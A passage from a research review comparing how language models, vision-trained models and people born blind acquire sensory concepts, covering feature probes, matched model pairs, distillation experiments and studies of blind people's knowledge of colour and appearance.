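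The same models did much better when they rated words. On 93 nouns that appeared in both tasks, they reached 78% of the human limit when rating and 32% when listing. So a model can rate a word as involving emotion and still rarely mention emotion when it describes the word.

*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared two measures of similarity among 30 words, one based on listed properties and the other on choices between words. The two measures matched for people but not for language models. The models it tested are old, but the gap between rating and listing in 2026 suggests that the problem remains. An engineer could ask a model to rate how deceptive some statements are and get human-like answers, then find that the model doesn't apply the same distinction when it writes a sales pitch.

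Chlapanis and colleagues examined the hidden states of two Gemma 3 models to see whether they contained the missing information while the models listed properties. They used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few active features out of thousands. They first collected candidate features that became active just before the model produced certain nouns, such as words for emotions. They then gave the models the listing task and recorded how active each feature was for each of the 751 rated nouns.

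For most of the 14 scales, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings. Picking the best of thousands of features exaggerates these correlations a little, but with 751 nouns, chance would hardly ever produce one above 0.2. Forcing a feature to stay highly active also changed which properties Gemma 3 4B listed. The feature for internal states raised the share of internal-state properties by 9.4%, and the social feature raised the share of social properties by 14.7%.

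The models therefore have information about feelings available while they list properties, but they make little use of it by default. It is less clear what the features represent. One of the best sensory features had a correlation of 0.58 with people's ratings, but it mostly responded to things people eat, so it may indicate only that a word involves taste, not which taste.

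## What adding images changes in otherwise matched models

A matched pair is two models that differ, as nearly as possible, only in whether their training included images. Comparing them comes much closer to isolating the effect of images than comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 does.

Such pairs exist because developers often build a multimodal model from a finished language model. They attach an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a series of vectors, and a small connector that converts these vectors into a form the language model can process alongside the vectors for words. They then continue training on pictures and text, usually adjusting the language model as well. Researchers can then leave out the pictures and give the original model and its vision-trained version the same words. Any difference between the two must come from the additional training.

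But that training includes more than pictures. Captions are text too, and they may mention that a lemon is yellow or lies on a blue plate, which most writers would leave out. The additional training also includes ordinary text and practice at answering questions. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, compared three pairs of language models (LLMs) and vision-language models (VLMs):

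| Original and vision-trained version | Additional training data | How developers changed the language model | Similarity of the pair's hidden states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B | About 1.4 trillion text and image tokens | Adjusted all its weights | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B and DeepSeek-VL-7B | About 400 billion tokens, many of them text | Adjusted all its weights | 0.81 |
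| Mistral-7B and Idefics2-8B | About 1.5 billion images and 225 billion text tokens | Trained small add-ons to its weights | 0.95 |

The last column gives RSA scores for 148 sentences. Two unrelated models, Qwen2 and Mistral, scored 0.57.

If a vision-trained model does better than the original language model, the additional text or training may be the reason rather than the pictures. The pictures might also have helped a model that does no better, because further training can damage skills it already had. The comparison lacks a control model that receives the same additional text and the same amount of training, but no pictures.

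### Counting shapes from drawing code

In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) designed a task in which seeing should clearly help. Each item is a short program that draws up to eight rectangles and trapeziums. Each line of code draws one edge, and the lines are in random order. A model receives either the program or the finished picture and has to count the rectangles and the trapeziums. Its answer is correct only if both counts are right.

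The program contains everything needed to answer. Suppose four of its lines connect the points (0, 0), (8, 0), (6, 3) and (2, 3) in a loop. The bottom edge is 8 units long and the top edge is 4, so the shape is a trapezium. Anyone who draws it can see this, but someone working from the numbers must first find the right four edges among as many as 32.

The main experiments used two pairs of models, one from the Qwen 2.5 family and the other Mistral Nemo and its vision-trained version, Pixtral. The vision-trained models did well when given the picture, but about as badly as the originals when given only the code. This was true when the models had to answer immediately, when the prompt included worked examples, and when they could also reason step by step.

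The study also tested a third pair, Vicuna and LLaVA. LLaVA was right only 6% of the time with the picture and 7% with the code, while Vicuna scored 9% with the code. Because LLaVA couldn't do the task even when it could see the shapes, its failure with the code is weak evidence about whether visual skills transfer to text. The researchers left this pair out of the rest of the study.

The models were much better at counting all the shapes, which requires only finding closed loops. They struggled mainly to tell rectangles from trapeziums. The task shows that vision training gave these models no useful new way to solve the problem. It doesn't show whether a model visualises, because a model could tell the two shapes apart by calculating the lengths of their sides, without anything like a mental picture.

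Singh and colleagues also looked for visual structure in the hidden states. They fitted linear probes to predict the number of rectangles and trapeziums from the models' hidden states for the code. In another test, they fitted linear formulas to match each program with its picture among 256 candidates, using picture vectors from DINOv2, the image model trained without captions. Both tests worked better on the trained language models than on a network with random weights, but the vision-trained models usually did no better than their originals. The matching test gave the same result for ordinary photographs and their captions, so the unusual drawing code can't fully explain the result.

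### Knowing a category and using it

Broad categories are a different kind of test, because text already contains a great deal about them. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) gave seven matched pairs of models written descriptions of scenes and asked questions about them. For example, if a description mentioned a dog, the question might be whether the scene contained any mammals. Each question came with four others that replaced the category with an unrelated one, such as fruit. A model had to get all five right, which would happen about 3% of the time by guessing.

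Six of the seven vision-trained models did better than their text-only originals, although the test included no pictures. Most of them did little better than chance when the researchers removed the scene descriptions, so they probably hadn't memorised the answers from an older, picture-based version of the dataset.

Vision training didn't seem to give the models more information about the categories themselves. When the researchers asked directly whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. They also compared the vectors that the models use to select output words. Distances between concepts correlated at 0.95 or more between the two models in every pair. The correlation with WordNet, a human-built hierarchy of word meanings, was between 0.38 and 0.43 for all the models.

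Qin and colleagues conclude that vision training mainly helps models use what they already know about categories. In the Qwen 2.5 pair, for instance, the vision-trained model's hidden states more cleanly separated questions with a correct category from questions with an unrelated one. Practice alone could explain this, because developers train such models to answer many questions about scenes.

The researchers also found a possible link between visual similarity and performance. The vision-trained Qwen model did better on categories whose members look alike, such as equines. The estimated effect of similarity was 0.52 (standard error 0.19), compared with 0.23 (standard error 0.17) for the original model. The difference is only slightly larger than its own standard error (about 0.25 if the estimates are independent), so this is weak evidence that vision training created the link.

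### Brain scans and backward eye movements

Wu and colleagues compared their three pairs with recordings of about 50 people reading science articles in a brain scanner, one sentence at a time. Cameras also tracked the readers' eyes, which sometimes jumped back to an earlier word. These jumps often happen when a reader needs earlier words to make sense of the current one.

The models received the same sentences and no images. For each pair of words, the researchers measured how much each model drew on the earlier word when it processed the later one. They used these measurements to predict how often a reader's eyes would jump from the later word back to the earlier one, and how the reader's brain responded during the jump. They tested each prediction on an article they hadn't used for fitting.

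The vision-trained models predicted brain activity almost exactly as well as their originals. The average differences in correlation, on the z scale, were −0.0006 for Qwen2, 0.0005 for DeepSeek and 0.0014 for the Mistral pair. The vision-trained Qwen2 and DeepSeek models predicted eye movements reliably better than their originals, but the improvements were very small. The Mistral pair showed no significant difference. When the researchers repeated the eye-movement test with hidden states, R² rose by about 0.002 for Qwen2 and 0.003 for DeepSeek.

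Overall, the models matched brain activity almost equally well, but the results differed slightly between sentences. The researchers scored each sentence by how strongly people associate its words with sight. The vision-trained Qwen2 predicted brain activity slightly worse than the original in the least visual fifth of sentences, by 0.0014, and slightly better in the most visual fifth, by 0.0030. The DeepSeek pair showed the same pattern, but the Mistral pair didn't. In the Qwen2 and DeepSeek pairs, a sentence's visual score explained only 2.0% to 2.8% of the variation between sentences.

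Pictures may have caused this difference, but captions could have had the same effect, since they mostly describe things people can see. The Mistral pair changed least during vision training, so its lack of improvement fits either explanation.

Experiments with single concepts have given mixed results too. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024) compared models with brain scans of 16 people who thought about 180 words, each shown in sentences or with pictures. When people and models both received sentences, two older vision-language models, VisualBERT and LXMERT, matched activity in the brain's language network better than the text-only BERT did. But LXMERT wasn't built from BERT's weights, so the two aren't strictly matched. The newer LLaVA-NeXT and IDEFICS2 showed no significant advantage over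 the language models they were built from.

When the words came with pictures, every vision-language model matched the brain scans better than its text-only counterpart. The comparison was uneven because only the vision-language models received the pictures. When the researchers removed the pictures from the input and compared the models with the same scans, IDEFICS2 still did better than Mistral, but LLaVA-NeXT matched visual brain areas worse than Llama 3 did.

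Bavaresco and Fernández (2025) found that language-only models did better when people saw isolated nouns and all models received only text, even for the more concrete nouns. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that people may not have drawn on much visual knowledge when they saw nouns without context. That could explain why vision training didn't help, but it doesn't obviously explain why the language-only models did better.

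Part of the difficulty is that brain scans are an imprecise way to detect what images add. In the sentence experiment, the best correlation between a model's distances and the brain's was only 0.10. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) reports that 15 models, some with vision and some without, all significantly matched activity in regions that respond consistently to a concept however it is presented. A model can therefore match these regions to some extent without images, but the match may not be precise enough to show what images add.

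### The same captions with and without pictures

Researchers can avoid the problem of extra text by training small models from scratch. *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas, 2023) compares models trained on captions alone with models trained on the same captions and their pictures. A third group learned from pictures labelled with individual words from the captions, so it couldn't learn which words appear together. The datasets ranged from 4,300 captioned pictures (about 64,000 words) to 2.1 million (about 32 million words).

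With little data, the models that learned from pictures and separate words were better than the caption-only models at judging how related two words are and at predicting properties, such as apples being edible. As the datasets grew, the caption-only models caught up or overtook them. The caption-only models were also better at identifying relations such as synonyms and opposites, and at telling nouns from verbs.

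The advantage from pictures may be somewhat overstated. The picture vectors came from an image encoder already trained on a large collection of unlabelled photographs, so a model with only 4,300 captions benefited from far more visual data than the pictures paired with those captions.

Combining pictures with full captions mostly failed to give the models the benefits of both. One model predicted each word of a caption with the picture available, and its judgements of how words are related were almost the same as those of a model trained without pictures. Another learned to match whole captions with pictures, and it learned less about individual words than when it received the words separately. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of information compete in current methods.

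Success with another method suggests that how researchers combine images and text matters. *Language with Vision* (2022) trained static word embeddings on small collections of text, then adjusted them with visual information. The adjusted embeddings matched human judgements of word similarity better than the originals.

Adding pictures doesn't always bring a model's judgements closer to people's. In the 2023 experiments, learning from pictures and separate words helped with concrete nouns but made judgements about verbs worse, perhaps because a still photograph shows little of an action. These models also differed from people on colour words. The researchers suggest that people judged words such as "red" and "green" as related because they name colours, while the models relied too much on how different the colours look.

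### Shared directions from the first layer

If vision training hardly changes how a model represents words, it might instead teach the model to represent pictures in a way that fits its representations of words. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) found that word and picture representations match from the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, a small multimodal model. Earlier work had found a match only in the middle and late layers.

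The researchers took the hidden state for a word such as "Jupiter" and subtracted the average for 100 other words, which left a direction specific to that concept. They then adjusted a plain grey image until its hidden states pointed in a similar direction, and asked GPT-5 what the result depicted. If GPT-5 recognised Jupiter, the word's hidden state must have contained something that corresponds to how Jupiter looks.

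When given a hint about the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and activities at the first layer, about 70% of the seasons and about 30% of the celebrations. A random guess among the seasons would be right a quarter of the time. Without hints, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals. It almost never recognised famous people or nationalities. Some of the recognised images contained the written word instead of a picture of the thing, which shows that the model can connect printed letters with a word, but not that it connects the word with what the thing looks like.

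Recognition also fell sharply in Gemma's middle layers, but not in another multimodal model, InternVL 3 8B, tested with the same method. A failure may only mean that the method couldn't find a suitable image, so the results are a lower limit on how well words and pictures match.

The experiment didn't include a text-only version of Gemma, so it can't show whether training moved the word "Jupiter" closer to pictures of Jupiter or moved the pictures closer to where the word already was. If training mostly moved the pictures, words and pictures could match in the first layer even though the model's concepts came almost entirely from text.

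A model may generalise differently from words and pictures even when they share a direction. Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues taught three multimodal models invented names for simple objects (*The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, 2025). For example, a green cube might be a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep", and the model then had to name a yellow cube. All three models relied more on shape when they saw photographs than when they read descriptions. When they read descriptions, they tended to rely more on whichever feature was mentioned first.

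Allen and colleagues suggest that the models may treat word order as a clue to what matters, because people usually mention a feature for a reason. A photograph of a green cube shows its colour whether or not it matters. In an odd-one-out task, two of the three models instead relied more on shape when given text, though this reversal was clear only for Claude. The same network can therefore draw different category boundaries from words and pictures, but the difference doesn't always go in the same direction.

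### Whether text had already supplied the visual structure

These results have two main possible explanations. The models may already have learned from text whatever visual structure could help them with words, so the images added little. Or the images may contain more useful structure that current training doesn't make available when a model processes text.

If text had already supplied everything useful, then even better training on pictures shouldn't improve performance on text. Singh and colleagues tested this with two copies of a vision-trained Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. One copy, the teacher, received a picture of the shapes. The other, the student, received only the code that draws it. The researchers trained the student to reproduce the teacher's hidden states at the point where an answer would begin, by reducing

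loss = average over layers of ‖h_student − h_teacher‖²,

after scaling each hidden state to length 1. Neither copy received the counting question or the correct counts.

The student then usually counted shapes from code better than both the original language model and the ordinary vision-trained one. It was trained on scenes with at most four shapes, but the improvement held for scenes with up to eight. The gains were modest when the prompt contained worked examples. The student scored 70.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 72.5% for the model it started from.

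This is evidence that text had not already supplied everything useful, at least for this task. But unlike the other models, the student had practised on programs of the same kind as those in the test, and the researchers note that this may have improved its results on the probes. Comparing it with a student that practised on the same programs without a teacher that saw pictures would show how much of the improvement came from vision.

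Ordinary vision training may fail to have this effect because it doesn't reward the model for imagining anything. When a training question concerns a picture, the picture is in the input, so the network can answer using the picture's vectors without working out similar vectors from words.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, nevertheless found signs that vision training affects how models reason about text. They subtracted a model's average hidden state for pictures from its average for text and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction v. They then removed this direction from each hidden state h while the model read text:

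h → h − (h · v)v.

If h is (3, 1) and v is (1, 0), for example, the result is (0, 1).

In Chameleon-7B, a multimodal model from Meta, this edit at a single layer reduced accuracy on following instructions to move around a grid by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 points. Removing random directions didn't have this effect. Most of the other models in the study also lost more accuracy on spatial tasks than on logic, although in one of them, BAGEL, the edit also reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems by 53.6 points.

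The researchers then removed the same directions from text-only models. Removing Chameleon's direction from LLaMA-7B made almost no difference, which they take as a sign that multimodal training had created the effect. But Meta trained Chameleon on text and images from the start instead of building it from LLaMA-7B, so a direction that matters in one network might mean nothing in the other. The Qwen 2.5 models are more closely related, and removing the vision-trained model's direction from the text-only model reduced spatial accuracy by 18.5 points more than logical accuracy. Text training alone had therefore produced part of the structure, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that vision training strengthened it.

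This is consistent with the shape-counting results. Removing a direction shows that a model relies on it, but not that the model reasons better than it would have without vision training. Zhang and colleagues cite Buzeta and colleagues (2026), who found that visual training improved generalisation on artificial text-only tasks, so vision training may sometimes help.

The better explanation probably depends on the kind of structure. For broad categories, text seems to have supplied most of it, since vision training left the distances between concepts almost unchanged. For exact shapes and positions, the teacher-student experiment suggests that models could gain more from pictures than they usually do. Shapes and positions are closer to the fine structure on which text-only models and people tend to differ.

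Most of these pairs also add vision late, to a language model already trained on trillions of words. A system trained on pictures and text together from the start, as some newer ones are, might organise its concepts differently. Most of the pictures in these experiments were still images, so even a perfectly matched pair would show little about what a learner gains from squeezing a lemon or loosening a tight lid.

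## What people born blind know about the visible world

People born blind offer the opposite comparison to vision training, which adds visual input to a learner that already has language. They lack sight but grow up with language, hearing, touch, taste, smell and the ability to move around and try things out. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (Speed, Poort and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that blind children hear much the same language as sighted children, even for purely visual words. So if the two groups end up with different concepts, the lack of sight is a likely reason.

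According to the neuroscientist Marina Bedny's summary for the National Eye Institute (2021), the philosopher John Locke's intuition was that a blind person could learn the arbitrary fact that marigolds are yellow but would still lack any deep understanding of colour.

### Sorting animals without having seen them

*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) tested 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people of similar age and education, and recruited 35 more sighted people online for comparison. Participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour.

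For each kind of sorting, the researchers recorded how often participants put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' results. They also scored how easily sighted people could describe their piles. The score is higher when descriptions are short and different people use the same words.

| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | One blind person with sighted group | One sighted person with sighted group | Ease of description |
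| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The first column is higher than the second in every row because averaging over a group removes individual quirks.

Blind people did worst on colour, even though it is the easiest feature to describe. If they mainly remembered what sighted people told them, they should have done best on it. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds can work out that they have feathers and wings, even if nobody has ever described one to her. Colour is harder to infer this way, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

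The blind participants' answers often followed this pattern. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich differed most in shape from the other two, 65% of sighted people chose the parrot, but 63% of blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants thought hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. More than half said sharks have scales, while most sighted people said skin. Sharks do have scales, but the scales are too fine to see easily.

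People born blind and sighted people agreed more about broad categories than about the animals within them. Both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people consistently judged bears to be larger than cows.

The argument from colour is incomplete, because people may rarely mention a property even if it is easy to describe. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence that people talk less about animals' colours than their shapes. But Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, cite work showing that it is surprisingly hard to extract animals' typical colours from sighted people's language. The poor result for colour may therefore be another effect of reporting bias. The mistakes about giraffes and hippos are better evidence that blind people infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is.

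### Why two lemons share a colour

Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* describes a 2021 follow-up study by Kim, Bedny and colleagues, who asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults what colour various objects commonly are. They also asked how likely two objects of the same kind, picked at random, are to be the same colour.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues report in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* that blind people often didn't know the specific colours of objects. All the sighted participants said that bananas are yellow and polar bears white, but only half of the blind participants did. Both groups, however, expected two bananas or two stop signs to be the same colour, but not two pairs of trousers.

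The second question tests whether people understand why things have the colours they do. A person can memorise that lemons are yellow without knowing whether the next lemon will be yellow too. To predict that, she needs to know that a lemon's colour comes from how the fruit grows, whereas a car's colour depends on what its maker or buyer wanted. Blind and sighted participants gave similar explanations. Some blind participants thought that polar bears are black and explained that black absorbs heat in a cold climate. They were wrong about the fur (the skin underneath is black), but their explanation made sense.

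In *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, Rosen reports that the researchers also asked about unfamiliar objects on an imaginary remote island. The two groups again made similar inferences, which they couldn't have done by remembering facts about those objects.

The theory of natural latents suggests one reason why the principle is easier to learn than the individual colours. Conversations about gardening, shopping, traffic and clothes all give hints about why things have the colours they do, so a learner can miss many of these hints and still work out the principle. But she may hear the colour of a polar bear's fur mentioned only a few times in her life.

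Blind people can also know how colours relate to one another. Ostarek and Bottini describe a study in which the similarity ratings of some people born blind produced the usual colour wheel. But blind people don't always use this knowledge. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which blind and sighted people's similarity judgements for common objects correlated above 0.88, yet blind people gave less weight to colour, even if they knew that bananas are yellow. Similarly, language models rate words as emotional but rarely mention emotions in their own descriptions.

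Some associations are weaker without sight. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (2018), Barilari, de Heering and colleagues asked 46 people who went blind before the age of three, and 46 sighted people, whether red or yellow is heavier. The reported statistics imply that 42 of the sighted people and 31 of the blind people chose red. Both results are well above chance, so blind people can probably pick up the association from language, but seeing colours seems to strengthen it. This is only one question with two possible answers, so it gives little evidence of how the two groups' concepts of red differ.

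### Touch, gestures and brain scans

People who can't see may rely more on their other senses. Speed and colleagues asked 17 people who had been blind since birth or early childhood, and 17 sighted people, to rate from 0 to 5 how strongly people experience the things named by 100 Dutch nouns through each of six senses. The average rating for sight was 4.09 in the blind group and 4.36 in the sighted group, not a significant difference. For touch, the blind group averaged 3.35 and the sighted group 2.74.

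The question was about people in general rather than the participants themselves, a change of wording that researchers also needed to get language models to rate words on the Lancaster scales. The similar ratings for sight therefore show that blind people know what others see, but not that sight plays the same part in their own concepts. Blind participants gave higher touch ratings than sighted participants did for food, instruments, tactile objects and things with a smell, so their own experience seems to have affected their answers about everyone. Their touch ratings were not higher for animals, perhaps because few people in either group handle animals such as alligators or storks.

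In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025) found a similar split using gestures, which can express shapes or movements that are hard to put into words. They gave 30 blind and 30 sighted Turkish speakers six seconds to convey a word such as "spoon", "bridge" or "lion" without speaking. Blind people were as likely as sighted people to produce a gesture for things they could handle, but less likely to do so for animals and large objects. They also traced outlines in the air and acted out animals with their bodies less often. When the same people listed features of each thing in words, the groups shared much knowledge but differed in fine detail, especially about animals.

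Brain scans show the same combination of shared categories and different details. In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (Hauptman, Elli and colleagues, 2024), 21 people born blind and 22 sighted people judged how similar pairs of words were while their brains were scanned. In both groups, part of the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain, responded more to animals than to places. The brain can therefore develop a specialised response to living things without ever seeing one. However, earlier studies found that a visual area that responds more strongly to animals in sighted people does so only weakly, or not at all, in blind people.

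Blind and sighted people's similarity judgements agreed most for verbs about the mouth, such as "bite", with a squared rank correlation of 0.87. They agreed least for birds (0.37) and mammals (0.47). Blind people also agreed less with one another about birds than sighted people did, so they don't seem to share an alternative way of arranging birds. Without sight, each person may fill in the details differently.

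Even where blind and sighted people agree on which colours are similar, their brains may store that knowledge differently. Ostarek and Bottini describe two experiments in which a colour-processing area of the visual cortex reflected the similarity of colours only in sighted people. In blind people, regions associated with language and abstract knowledge reflected it. Two learners can therefore know much the same colour similarities although only one of them connects them to the experience of seeing.

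### The same questions for people and GPT-4

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 to estimate how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. The objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. In each pair, having many colours helped only one of the objects serve its purpose.

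The blind participants, the sighted participants and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the things that benefit from them. The table shows how closely their answers correlated, first across all the things and then for the difference within each pair:

| Comparison | All 60 things | Difference within pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sighted people with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
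| GPT-4 with blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 with sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 |

(The first column averages correlations for individual people, while the second uses group averages, so the columns aren't directly comparable.)

Within pairs, GPT-4 agreed with blind people (0.60) but not significantly with sighted people (0.23). This makes sense if blind people and GPT-4 both rely on language while sighted people also remember what they have seen. But with only 30 pairs, chance could account for part of the difference. The researchers describe this version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, whereas other studies treat GPT-4 as having learned from images too.

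Similar answers can also come from different methods. The blind participants' estimates correlated at 0.82 with other people's ratings of how much colour helps each thing function, and one participant explained that colours catch a child's attention. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues take this as evidence that blind people reason from the maker's intentions, but they leave open whether GPT-4 does the same or draws on a much larger store of remembered text. When asked about instruction manuals, GPT-4 based its answer on "most I've seen", a phrase that makes sense only for a writer who can see.

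A simpler model's estimates also match blind people's judgements slightly better than sighted people's. *Embodied language of emotions* compares Italian speakers' judgements of how emotions relate to the body with estimates from a model based on word statistics. The estimates correlated at 0.38 with the judgements of people born blind and at 0.29 with those of sighted people. The two groups' judgements correlated far more strongly with each other, at above 0.79.

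In a larger study, Douglas Guilbeault and his collaborators asked more than 500 men with normal vision, more than 150 colour-blind men and GPT-3.5 which colours best fit various words. Guilbeault told Stanford (2025) that statistical inferences about colour "can get you surprisingly far", but that bodily experience is also critical to human thinking.

### One missing sense and all of them

These studies are good evidence that a person born blind can share most concepts with sighted people. They are much weaker evidence that a learner can do so without any senses and without acting. Trott also warns against treating blind people and language models as comparable.

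Ostarek and Bottini explain part of the difference by distinguishing concepts that people can learn through more than one sense from those tied to a single sense. Blind people can learn shape and size by touch. Even "stare" has a counterpart in muscular effort and attention, and things that glimmer are usually smooth to the touch. So blind people's understanding of these words may not come from language alone.

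Removing one source of information does little harm if another source carries the same information. Take four facts about a lemon, and suppose that the sources are as follows:

| Fact | Sight | Touch and movement | Taste | Text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is yellow | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| It is sour | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| One end has a small, blunt point | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely |
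| This one needs a firm squeeze | No | Yes | No | No |

A blind person can still learn all four, while a text-only model can easily learn the first two, might learn the third and can't learn the fourth. Language or another sense might make up for most of the loss of any one sense, but you couldn't infer from this what would happen if you removed all of them.

Blind people also learn about space and cause directly, through touch and movement. A blind child can walk from the kitchen to the hall, feel that a cup fits inside a bowl, and push the cup off the table to find out what happens. *Sensitivity to Geometric Shape Regularity Emerges Independently of Vision* reports that people born blind develop a sense of geometric regularity. According to *Visuospatial experience shapes the form of gestures*, blind speakers' gestures track motion through space more precisely than sighted speakers' gestures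 do.

The body may also contribute to a blind person's understanding of the word "see". Dutriaux and Bottini (2025), in *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, had 25 blind and 25 sighted people memorise phrases such as "to take a guitar" and "to see a guitar", with their hands either on the table or behind their backs. Both groups remembered phrases about actions less well with their hands behind their backs. For phrases about seeing, hand position affected only the blind group's memory, which would make sense if blind people connect seeing with exploring by hand. But they remembered these phrases better with their hands behind their backs, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, so it isn't clear how the connection works.

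Colour is the closest parallel to text-only learning, because only sight detects it. Blind people learn a good deal about colour from language, including how colours are related and why things have them. But a blind person connects colour words to things she knows in other ways. She has felt and tasted ripe and unripe bananas, so when someone tells her that green bananas are unripe, she knows what difference the colour indicates. In Harnad's terms, she already has grounded words that she can use to build new ones. A text-only model has to learn both colour and ripeness from text.

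*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) also notes that blind people have touch and hearing while language models don't. In its test of words about the senses, most models did worse on visual words than on words for the other senses. Models trained on images did no better than their text-only counterparts, so a lack of images can't be the only reason for the models' mistakes.

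The closest human counterpart to a text-only model would be someone like Izzy, whom Mandelkern and Linzen imagined living in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. Even Izzy would have a human brain and could choose what to write.

Language models have an advantage over people born blind in one respect, because they are trained on far more text than any person could read. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues report that GPT-4 describes aardvarks as brown and axolotls as pink, while many blind people don't know the colour of a polar bear. But reporting bias can lead smaller language models to call bananas green, a mistake that blind people don't seem to make.
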